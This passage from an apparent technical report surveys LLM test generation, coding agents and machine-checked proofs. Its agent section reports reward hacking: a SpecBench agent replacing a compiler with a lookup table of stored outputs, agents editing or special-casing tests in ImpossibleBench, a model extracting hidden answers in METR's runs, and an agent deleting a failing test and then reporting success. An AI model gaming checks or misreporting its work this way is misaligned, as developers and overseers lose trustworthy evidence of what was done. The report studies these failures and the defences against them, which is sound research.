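Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and the test protecting it, through later changes to the projects. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed with the fault present. Most of the other pairs dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven tests ever began to detect the fault. The study's design partly explains this persistence, because the researchers put the same fault back into each later version and nobody revised the generated tests. In a real project, a user might report the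 wrong result and prompt a fix.

The projects' own tests missed most of these faults. A developer's test later exposed the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. If a developer eventually fixes one of the remaining faults, the generated test will fail on the corrected code, and the developer will have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

These were artificial faults, and the study used one fairly small model. A stronger model might notice more of them, but under the usual acceptance rule it would still have to discard or rewrite any test that failed because of a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools report such a test to the developer as a possible fault in the code. (The next section covers agents that exploit the tests they are given.)

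### Expected values for inputs outside the task

Taking expected values from a correct program seems safer. Programming contests provide many such programs because their websites store accepted submissions. A common shortcut is to run one accepted program on each generated input and use its output as the expected value.

Suppose a contest asks for the median of a list with at least one number, and a generator produces an empty list. The accepted program happens to print 0, while several rejected programs crash. These crashes are not errors, because the task never defined an answer for an empty list, even though the test appears to have caught several faults.

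*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this shortcut can mislead. The researchers used two models and two groups of contest tasks, 142 for development and 114 for a separate evaluation. In the basic method, a model wrote up to three tests for a task. A second method, called evolution, added six inputs made by small automatic changes to the first ones, then selected the three tests that caught the most rejected programs. The researchers scored the selected tests on a different set of rejected programs.

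When one accepted program supplied the expected values, evolution seemed to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more of the rejected programs than the basic method. The researchers then ran the other accepted programs on the selected inputs and removed every test on which any of them failed or disagreed. The gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Relying on one accepted program had inflated the gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points.

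The audit also revealed that, with the same number of candidate tests, simply asking the model for more tests beat evolution by 6.01 to 18.83 points. Checking against just one more accepted program provided much of the protection, cutting evolution's apparent gain to about 4 points.

Accepted programs can disagree even on a valid input, so two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 of the 1,110 disputed inputs without seeing how any program had behaved. From their judgements, Liang and colleagues estimated that both reviewers would call 94.41% of the disputed inputs invalid and 3.60% valid. The reviewers needed the problem statement to decide, because it defines the allowed inputs.

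### Writing tests from requirements

The evidence so far favours having the model write expected values from a description of the task, without seeing the code. The model must still work out each answer. In the contest study, the two models, which were small (7 and 9 billion parameters), also proposed expected outputs from the problem statement. On the separate evaluation tasks, these matched the accepted programs' outputs only 28% and 50% of the time, even though the comparison included only inputs on which all the accepted programs agreed.

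Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried the approach on ten real bugs in a Java library. For each bug, they compared the faulty code with the fix and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the correct behaviour. They gave five models this requirement, along with the function's name and types so that the answers would compile. The models saw neither the code nor any examples. Each had to write a program that gives the expected result for any input.

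Ma and Eisty compared these answers with an oracle they wrote from the same requirement, and with the library. For four of the five models, the answers agreed slightly more often with the requirement than with the library. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 88.9% agreement with the requirement and 85.9% with the library, and Mistral-7B did worst, at 66.2% and 64.4%. The gap is small, but it is in the direction one would hope for from models that have not seen the code.

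Results varied greatly from bug to bug. All five models handled a rule about time zones and calendars perfectly. None did well on a rule for choosing a number's type by its digit count, and most had trouble with a requirement about when to preserve spaces. Mistral-7B produced one answer that did not compile. Ratings of how technical or ambiguous each requirement was did not predict accuracy, although ten bugs are too few to rule out a connection.

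The percentages are rates of agreement over test cases, not shares of bugs caught. The setting was also favourable because Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements after seeing the fixes, so they knew which behaviour had gone wrong and could describe it. A manager who writes a requirement before the program exists doesn't know which detail a programmer will get wrong, and may leave it out.

A model asked to test "return the median" will probably write a test that requires 3 for the list 1, 2, 4, 9. If the requester wanted the lower middle value, 2, the test will reject a correct program.

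A model can still write a poor test when given a clear description and an input that reveals the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that tests written by models given both detected at most about 30% of the faults. The study excluded easy faults, so the rate for everyday bugs may be higher. The researchers concluded that people still need to check the expected values.

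### What one would point to in defence of a verdict

The line `assert median([1, 2, 9]) == 2` looks the same whether the 2 comes from a written requirement, a trusted program or a model's guess. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and classifies their oracles by source of authority, meaning what one would point to in defending an oracle's verdict. It distinguishes seven sources. The table shows how each applies to the median function and how many studies use it as their main source.

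| Source of authority | What one would point to | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written request for a median | 35 |
| Current implementation | The function's own output, or its existing tests | 17 |
| The model's knowledge | What the model learned about medians in training | 17 |
| A person's criteria | A reviewer's decision about this output | 7 |
| A separate program | Another median function, such as Python's | 5 |
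| An earlier version | The output before the latest change | 2 |
| General rules | The absence of a crash or malformed output | 0 |

No study falls in the last row because the review covered only oracles that a model contributes to, and detecting a crash does not need a model. Four studies used general rules as a secondary source.

In 42 of the 83 studies, just over half, the oracle used no specification. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their search may have missed about four relevant studies. If all four had used specifications, the share without one would fall to just under half. The review also excluded work that had not passed peer review. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), an overview from the previous year, found a similar pattern. Of the approaches it examined, 75% gave the model the program under test and 30% gave it a specification.

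Tests that need no specification are attractive because most everyday software doesn't have one. As the table shows, though, if the only reason to expect 4 is that the function returns 4, the test gives a developer who disputes that value no independent reason to believe it.

Mughal and Bilal distinguish an oracle's source of authority from the way it computes its verdict. Asking a model to judge an output, for example, is one way to compute a verdict. The user's grounds for accepting that verdict depend on whether the model applies a written requirement, a reviewer's criteria or its own expectations.

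They also argue that an oracle's source limits how far anyone should trust the oracle. They state that their ordering of the seven sources is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates for them. They add that a faulty specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program. The comparison by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis supports one part of the ordering, because descriptions led to better tests than faulty code did, but it does not rank the other sources.

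The reviewed studies could not easily supply the missing measurements. In 52 of them, the researchers judged the oracles by comparing them with known ones. In only 13, the researchers tested whether the oracles caught faults added to a program.

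## Coding agents that pass the visible tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and read the results. Programmers often give an agent a task description and some tests, and let it revise its program until the tests pass. These tests can come from someone who knows the task, unlike a regression oracle, which copies its expected values from the code. They are still only a partial specification, and the agent can see which cases they cover.

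Suppose the tests for a median function require 2 for the list [1, 2, 9] and 5 for the list [3, 5, 40]. The agent's first version returns the mean, so it fails both. The agent could pass both tests by fixing the function so that it sorts the list and returns the middle value. It could also pass them by adding two lines that return 2 and 5 for exactly these lists and keeping the mean for all others.

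### Why revision weakens the evidence

A function that passes tests its programmer has never seen is probably right for many other lists too, because few wrong functions would happen to return both expected values. A programmer who has seen the tests can make almost any function pass. The tests rule out the same functions in both cases, but a pass is weaker evidence about untested lists when the programmer has seen the tests.

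Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference. Let q be the probability that an agent passes the tests even though it cannot do the task. If the tests are correct, an agent that can do the task always passes, so

odds that the agent can do the task, given a pass = odds before the test × 1/q.

If a wrong program passes by luck one time in twenty and the agent has one attempt, q is 0.05 and a pass multiplies the odds by 20. If the agent makes up to 20 independent attempts and submits one that passes, then

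q = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. An agent that copies the expected values into its program always passes, so q is 1 and the pass is no evidence at all.

Revision also corrects real mistakes, so the final program may well be better than the first version. But because the agent used the visible tests to revise the program, those tests can't measure how well the program handles other inputs. Measuring that requires held-out tests, which the agent does not see.

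### The gap in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on 30 systems-programming tasks. In the researchers' reference versions, the smallest task, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, an operating system kernel, takes 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. The researchers hold back an average of 93 more tests for scoring.

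The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The reference version passes both sets, and Zhao and colleagues state that the held-out tests require nothing the specification doesn't already contain. They define the gap as

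gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores were too similar to separate strong models from weak ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which version of a program to refine. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge benchmark tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

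The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points. Zhao and colleagues report a worst gap of 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length is only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21), and some of the test suites are small. The SQL database, for example, has 11 held-out tests, so failing one lowers the score by about nine points.

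In the most extreme example, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software ranked versions by their score on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler in favour of the table.

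Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose, but add that the agent did not do it deliberately.

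The gap therefore measures how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, not how often agents cheat. Part of the gap would probably exist even if the agent had never seen a test, because combining features is harder than implementing them one by one.

An earlier study, which the researchers include in an appendix, gives better evidence about revision. Three models had to speed up small routines for graphics processors. The models could see how fast each routine ran on its own, but the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of revision to 57.8 after 100.

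Human supervision does not remove the problem if the tests leave out part of the task. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision. Its developers had used more than 900 test programs, all of them valid, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters.

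That 14.5-point gap is probably smaller than the true gap. Of the 299 tests labeled held-out, 150 came from the same collection the developers had used, so they were not held out for this compiler.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

A failed held-out test does not show whether the agent misunderstood the task or took a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes these cases by giving agents tests they should not be able to pass honestly. It changes the tests for 103 programming-contest problems and 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects.

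In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected value. For example, a test for the median might require 3 for the list 1, 2, 9, when the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one with a different answer, so the same list would have to give both 2 and 3. They told the agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicted the description.

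GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and handled it as a special case.

The conflicting version is the cleaner measure because no ordinary function can return two different answers for the same list. An agent may occasionally pass a one-off test honestly by writing a program that accepts more than the description asks for. Zhong and colleagues think this explains most of the few passes by agents that could not see the tests.

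Letting the models submit several times with feedback raised their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

These models are now old, but newer ones also take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, the next lowest was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. CheatBench and ImpossibleBench use different tasks, so their figures can't show whether cheating rates have changed.

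Coding agents have fewer occasions to take shortcuts in everyday work than in a benchmark designed to provoke them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it could not get to pass, then reported that it had converted the set.

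### Three scores for one model

Shortcuts also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

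METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same tools. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs. The third column of the table shows why, using a hypothetical model that attempts ten long tasks, solves three legitimately, fails three and cheats on four.

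| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate of the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | 3 of 10 |
| Discard the run | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | 3 of 6 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | 7 of 10 |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or leave it too high, because undetected cheating counts as success. Discarding the runs requires assuming that the remaining tasks are similar, but it left METR with no data for several of the long ones.

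METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### When the hidden tests are wrong

Held-out tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified takes each problem from a bug that developers have already fixed, and scores a model's solution with hidden tests from the real fix. Three engineers reviewed each of its 500 problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

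OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 problems (59.4%).

The audit covered problems that models often failed, not a random sample. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem hard to pass, so this selection would have included many of the flawed problems. The 82 flawed problems found are about 16% of the full set, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

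The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one example, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a solution that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out. One bug fix had resolved three reported issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

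A model that passes such a test must have guessed the missing requirement or learned it elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the software release that had introduced it. The flawed tests were therefore unintentionally somewhat like ImpossibleBench, except that a pass was evidence of memory and counted in the model's favour.

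The same benchmark also misses errors. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by older models. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style, but a considerable share were for basic faults in what the code did.

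Maintainers' judgments are imperfect too. They approved only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted the results to that baseline. The adjusted approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average.

### What each remedy adds

Held-out tests, generated properties and tests that the agent cannot edit are common ways to prevent shortcuts. They prevent different kinds of shortcuts, and only the first two add to the specification.

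| Remedy | What it adds to the specification | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Expected values for cases the agent has not seen | Stored answers | Errors outside those cases |
| Generated properties | Rules that must hold on newly created inputs | Stored answers | Errors that obey the rules |
| Tests the agent cannot edit | Nothing | Changed or deleted tests | Stored answers |

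The evidence is best for held-out tests, which exposed both the table of stored outputs and the databases whose features did not work together. Showing the agent more tests instead, including tests that combine features, had mixed results in SpecBench. It cut the gap for the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

In ImpossibleBench, hiding all the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original problems because they had less information about what the code should do. SpecBench avoids this by making some tests visible and holding out others. A developer must then avoid sending the agent back every time a held-out test fails, because after enough rounds the agent will have fitted its program to those tests as well.

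The agent must also be unable to find the hidden tests or a stored solution. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on new problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues had found more cheating on easier tasks, but all their tasks were impossible, so the "easy" ones may have been those whose code an agent could quickly understand and work around.

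Developers report that removing one shortcut often reveals another. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the model developer Poolside, describes how the company removed reference solutions that its agent had been finding in the test environment, then discovered further shortcuts that changes to the benchmark alone could not prevent. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% in a standard test environment and 82.0% in a stricter one. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on another benchmark.

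Property tests with generated inputs need less secrecy, because the inputs do not exist until the program is finished. For the median, a script could generate random lists of three or more numbers and check that raising the largest number leaves the median unchanged. An agent that knew this rule in advance would still have no list of answers to copy.

There is less evidence for this remedy with coding agents. The nearest example is ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program it can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, another agent writes the tests by exploring the original program. The benchmark keeps a test only if the original passes it and a dummy program fails it. This removes tests that are wrong about the original or too easy to pass, but it also makes any bug in the original part of the specification. The tests also check particular behaviours,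 not general rules. Models can propose general rules, but someone has to check them before they are used, as with the relations for fuzz drivers.

Preventing agents from editing tests is simple and reliably stops one kind of shortcut. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, the grading software discards the agent's changes to the relevant test files and installs its own copies, so the agent gains nothing by weakening those tests. In ImpossibleBench, read-only tests worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but they did not stop agents from writing special cases into the program. Protecting the tests would not have stopped the table of stored outputs in SpecBench either, since it left the tests unchanged.

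Explicit instructions take less effort than any of these measures and sometimes work surprisingly well. On the conflicting contest problems, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents that had to install software sometimes made up replacements for missing components. A rule against this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke the rule just after quoting it.

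Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the task by asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. When an agent asks for help, a person can compare the description with the test and correct whichever is wrong.

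## Machine-checked proofs of wrongly stated theorems

An agent can pass tests by storing the expected answers, because tests cover only some inputs. A proof can cover every input, and a program called a proof assistant can check it without human help. Most of the research described here uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people and models write theorems and proofs as code.

A Lean user writes a formal statement and a proof of it. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, and that the steps together prove the statement. Users can skip a step with the keyword `sorry`, but Lean then issues a warning.

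Unlike a pass on visible tests, a proof is just as convincing after many attempts, because even twenty thousand attempts to prove a false statement will not produce a valid proof. Lean therefore suits models, which can generate many candidate proofs and keep any that the kernel accepts.

The kernel receives only the formal statement and the proof, not the theorem the user had in mind. Like the check c in the argument at the start of this report, it therefore returns the same verdict whatever the user meant. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, repeated attempts may also produce a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

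### Two small theorems

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. When a Lean user subtracts one natural number from another, the result has to be a natural number too, so Lean returns 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative. It accepts this line, in which `rfl` asks Lean to confirm that both sides have the same value:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

Suppose a textbook states that (a − b) + b = a for all integers. If a translator declares a and b as natural numbers in Lean, the statement becomes false, because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2. The same change makes "a − b is never negative" true, although it is false for integers. Nobody can prove the first translation, so the user will probably look for a mistake, but the second is easy to prove, and Lean does not warn the user that it differs from the original statement.

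The second theorem is about natural numbers below zero:

```lean
theorem square_negative (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ^ 2 < 0 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

In words, if a natural number n is below 0, then its square is below 0. This is false for integers, since the square of −1 is 1. Lean accepts the version for natural numbers because none are below 0, so there are no counterexamples. The same one-line proof would work if the conclusion were changed to "its square is above 0" or "n equals 7". Mathematicians call such a statement vacuously true.

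Default values like the 0 in 2 − 3 also occur in less obvious places. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But a translator may define n with a Lean function that returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the claim.

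### Measuring whether a translation is faithful

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from prose into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the prose. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of faithful translation with the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The table shows three possible translations.

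| Translation | Status |
|---|---|
| If the set is not empty, it has a point where the function is at least as large as at every other point | Faithful |
| The same without the condition that the set is not empty | False, because an empty set has no points |
| For every point, some point has a value at least as large | Trivially true, because each point can serve as its own partner |

The trivial version only changes the order of "for every" and "some". It is the most dangerous of the three because Lean accepts a proof of it. If somebody adds it to a library as the extreme value theorem, later users may cite it as a deep result.

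The easiest measure of translation quality is the type-checking rate, the share of translations that Lean accepts as well formed. For a statement without a proof, the translator writes `sorry` in place of the proof. All three versions in the table pass this check, which uses only Lean's rules.

A stricter check compares the translation with a reference statement by using Lean to prove that each implies the other. This requires a trusted reference, which new mathematics does not have. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four university textbooks that contain no formal code, and notes that a statement may have several faithful versions in Lean.

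Proving two statements equivalent can also mislead. Bastounis and colleagues mention a translator who turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are theorems, so they are logically equivalent, and a powerful prover could show this by proving each separately. The comparison is informative only if the prover must derive one statement from the other in simple steps. That restriction will cause some false alarms, because two faithful translations can look very different.

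Back-translation checks a Lean statement without a reference answer. A model turns the statement back into prose, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. But the second translation can also contain mistakes. A model that reads the trivial version under the title "extreme value theorem" may write out the familiar theorem from memory. Bastounis and colleagues note more generally that someone still has to establish that the back-translation is faithful.

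Researchers also ask models to judge faithfulness directly, with increasingly detailed instructions. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) must quote the sentence that each Lean statement translates before giving a verdict. *FaithSieve* (2026) has its judge score four aspects, including whether the objects are the same and whether implications run in the same direction. A translation with a high total still fails if it scores badly on a critical aspect. These judges can use the original prose, which the kernel cannot, but they can also misread it.

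*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) allows the verdict "not decidable" when reasonable readings of a text lead to different answers about whether its formal translation is faithful. For example, this verdict would apply if a translator formalized "return the median" as returning the lower of two middle values.

It also keeps faithfulness separate from truth, because a faithful translation of a false statement is false. In *Beyond Compilation*, 18 of the 227 statements were either false as written or had lost their context when the researchers extracted them. A model that repairs one of these may help the reader, but its translation hides an error in the source. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". It uses "error induction" for turning a valid claim into a false one and "semantic drift" for any other change of meaning.

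A program can detect some cases of error induction by searching for numbers that satisfy the translated claim's conditions but not its conclusion. For example, the numbers 2 and 3 give a counterexample to the bad translation of (a − b) + b = a. The search cannot detect the error in `square_negative` because that theorem has no counterexamples.

### What benchmarks and large collections leave unchecked

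Mistranslations also affect tests of how well models prove theorems. MiniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition problems, supplies formal statements and counts how many a system can prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* points out that miniF2F and similar benchmarks treat these statements as correct. A model can therefore gain a point on a problem that mistranslation has made trivial, and miss one on a problem that mistranslation has made false.

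Lean can accept a large translation that contains serious errors. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations that Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read parts of the translation. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Meta counted about 60% of an algebraic geometry book as done, but Brian Nugent found that the finished parts were exactly those that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained.

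These comments come from an online discussion and concern at most two of the 26 books, so they do not give an error rate for the collection. They do show that acceptance by Lean is very weak evidence of faithfulness when a model writes the statements. Meta had also checked for faithfulness, but mainly by asking other models.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no improvement in models can remove the problem entirely. Their proof generalises the example of the nonexistent r. To translate such a passage faithfully, a translator must know whether the number it refers to exists. For some families of equations, no program can always decide this, even if it is given a solution to the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will stop.

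The result is about a translator that never fails on any text, so it does not show that a particular theorem is hard to translate. A translator can also write the assumption into the theorem, as "if such an n exists", and let the reader decide whether it does. The difficulty in everyday translation is more modest, because somebody has to read the formal statement, look up every definition it uses and compare it with the prose.

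### Program verifiers and weak postconditions

A program verifier does for code roughly what Lean's kernel does for a theorem. The programmer writes a contract, which consists of a precondition P, describing the inputs that the function must handle, and a postcondition Q, describing what must hold afterwards. For a function f that takes an input and returns an output, the verifier tries to prove that

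P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) for every input x.

If verification succeeds, the function meets its contract on every allowed input, which no number of tests can establish. Whether that is useful depends on the contract. Suppose the postcondition for a sorting routine requires only that the numbers in the result never decrease. A routine that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains no number smaller than the one before.

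The table shows how stronger postconditions rule out more wrong outputs when the input is 2, 1, 2.

| Postcondition | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | An empty list |
| The result is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 2 |
| The result is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

An impossible precondition has the same effect as the condition "n below 0" in the Lean theorem. If a contract covers only lists whose length is negative, any code passes.

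*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write what a verifier needs. VeriFast checks C programs, including how they use memory, but it often cannot complete a proof unless programmers add loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop) and instructions that guide it through the program's data. Similar work with Dafny, another verifier, took experts four person-years for the system that controls access to Amazon's cloud services.

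The researchers wrote three descriptions of what each of 303 C functions should do: one in plain language, one as a formal contract, and one as a more complete contract. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had one attempt per description, without feedback from the verifier. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 results, or 31.4%. The share rose from 24.6% for plain-language descriptions to 39.9% for the more complete contracts. Newer models with several attempts would probably do better.

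To find out what went wrong, Fan and colleagues repaired 354 failed results by hand and recorded 1,652 errors.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile | VeriFast cannot parse or type-check the text | A contract in the wrong place | 383 (23%) |
| Practical | The logic is sound, but VeriFast needs more guidance | A missing step that joins two parts of a list | 1,167 (71%) |
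| Theoretical | The logic is wrong or too weak | An invariant that guarantees ten numbers where the proof needs ten zeros | 102 (6%) |

The sample favoured functions that the models often failed, so the shares may differ for easier code. Still, most of the errors did not indicate a fault in the program. If code meets its contract but VeriFast rejects it because a hint is missing, the rejection is a false alarm. These errors waste time, but nobody will mistake the rejected code for a verified program.

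A weakened contract is harder to notice because it makes verification easier. Fan and colleagues allowed the models to change the contracts and the code, then compared each result with the original. They judged 87% of the contracts equivalent, 5% stronger, 4% weaker and 3% different in some other way. All but two of the 116 weakened contracts came from plain-language descriptions, and one in eight results from those descriptions had a weakened contract. The models also changed what the code did in 9% of the results. VeriFast's success rate doesn't account for either kind of change, so some of the 855 verified functions may have met a contract different from the one requested.

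Human judgment of faithfulness was unreliable. At least two researchers compared each pair of contracts, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The plain-language descriptions were often ambiguous, and the researchers initially disagreed on more than 275 of the results from them.

Even experts may write a contract that leaves out a function's main purpose. One function in the study adds a value to the end of a linked list, in which each item stores the address of the next. Its contract requires only that the input list and the returned list have no loops, so a function that returned the old list unchanged would also pass. The contract is still useful for proving that the code handles memory safely.

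### Specifications written from the code

Models can also write contracts for existing code. In *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs*, Fu, Xu and Kim (2025) did this for Move, a language for programs that manage digital money. Their system used OpenAI's o3-mini model and produced contracts that the verifier accepted for 300 of 357 functions. About a third of the clauses it wrote covered behaviour that the experts' contracts had missed.

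The system tests for weak contracts. Once the verifier accepts a contract, the system deletes random parts of the code to measure how much of it the contract covers. If the verifier still accepts the shortened program, the contract does not depend on the deleted part. For example, deleting the lines that copy the numbers into the sorting routine's result would make the routine return an empty list. The verifier would still accept it because an empty list is in order, which would show that the contract "the result is in order" is too weak.

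Deleting code cannot show that a contract specifies the wrong result. A model given the faulty median function, which returns the mean, might derive the postcondition "the result times the length of the list equals the sum". This covers the whole calculation, so deleting any of it makes verification fail. The contract gets a perfect score even though it requires the mean, just as the regression test for the same function reached 100% coverage with an expected value of 4. Fu and colleagues accept that writing specifications after the code is not ideal, but developers with little time often work in that order, and a late specification can still catch later mistakes.

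### A correct Lean proof beside a wrong prose proof

Even if a model translates a theorem faithfully, it may change the proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

namely that p(x) is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They supplied a false proof, which claimed that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but a reader who took Lean's verdict as approval of the original argument would be wrong.

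A loop that rewards only acceptance by Lean encourages the model to depart from the original proof. When that proof has a gap, a faithful translation fails, and the model has to find another argument to succeed. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) notes that most work on autoformalization concerns statements, and presents a system for geometry that also tries to preserve the steps of the proof.

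The distinction matters for a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof claiming that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some intermediate results differ. One result in the paper limits the size of a function N⁻¹F in terms of another function, F:

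paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

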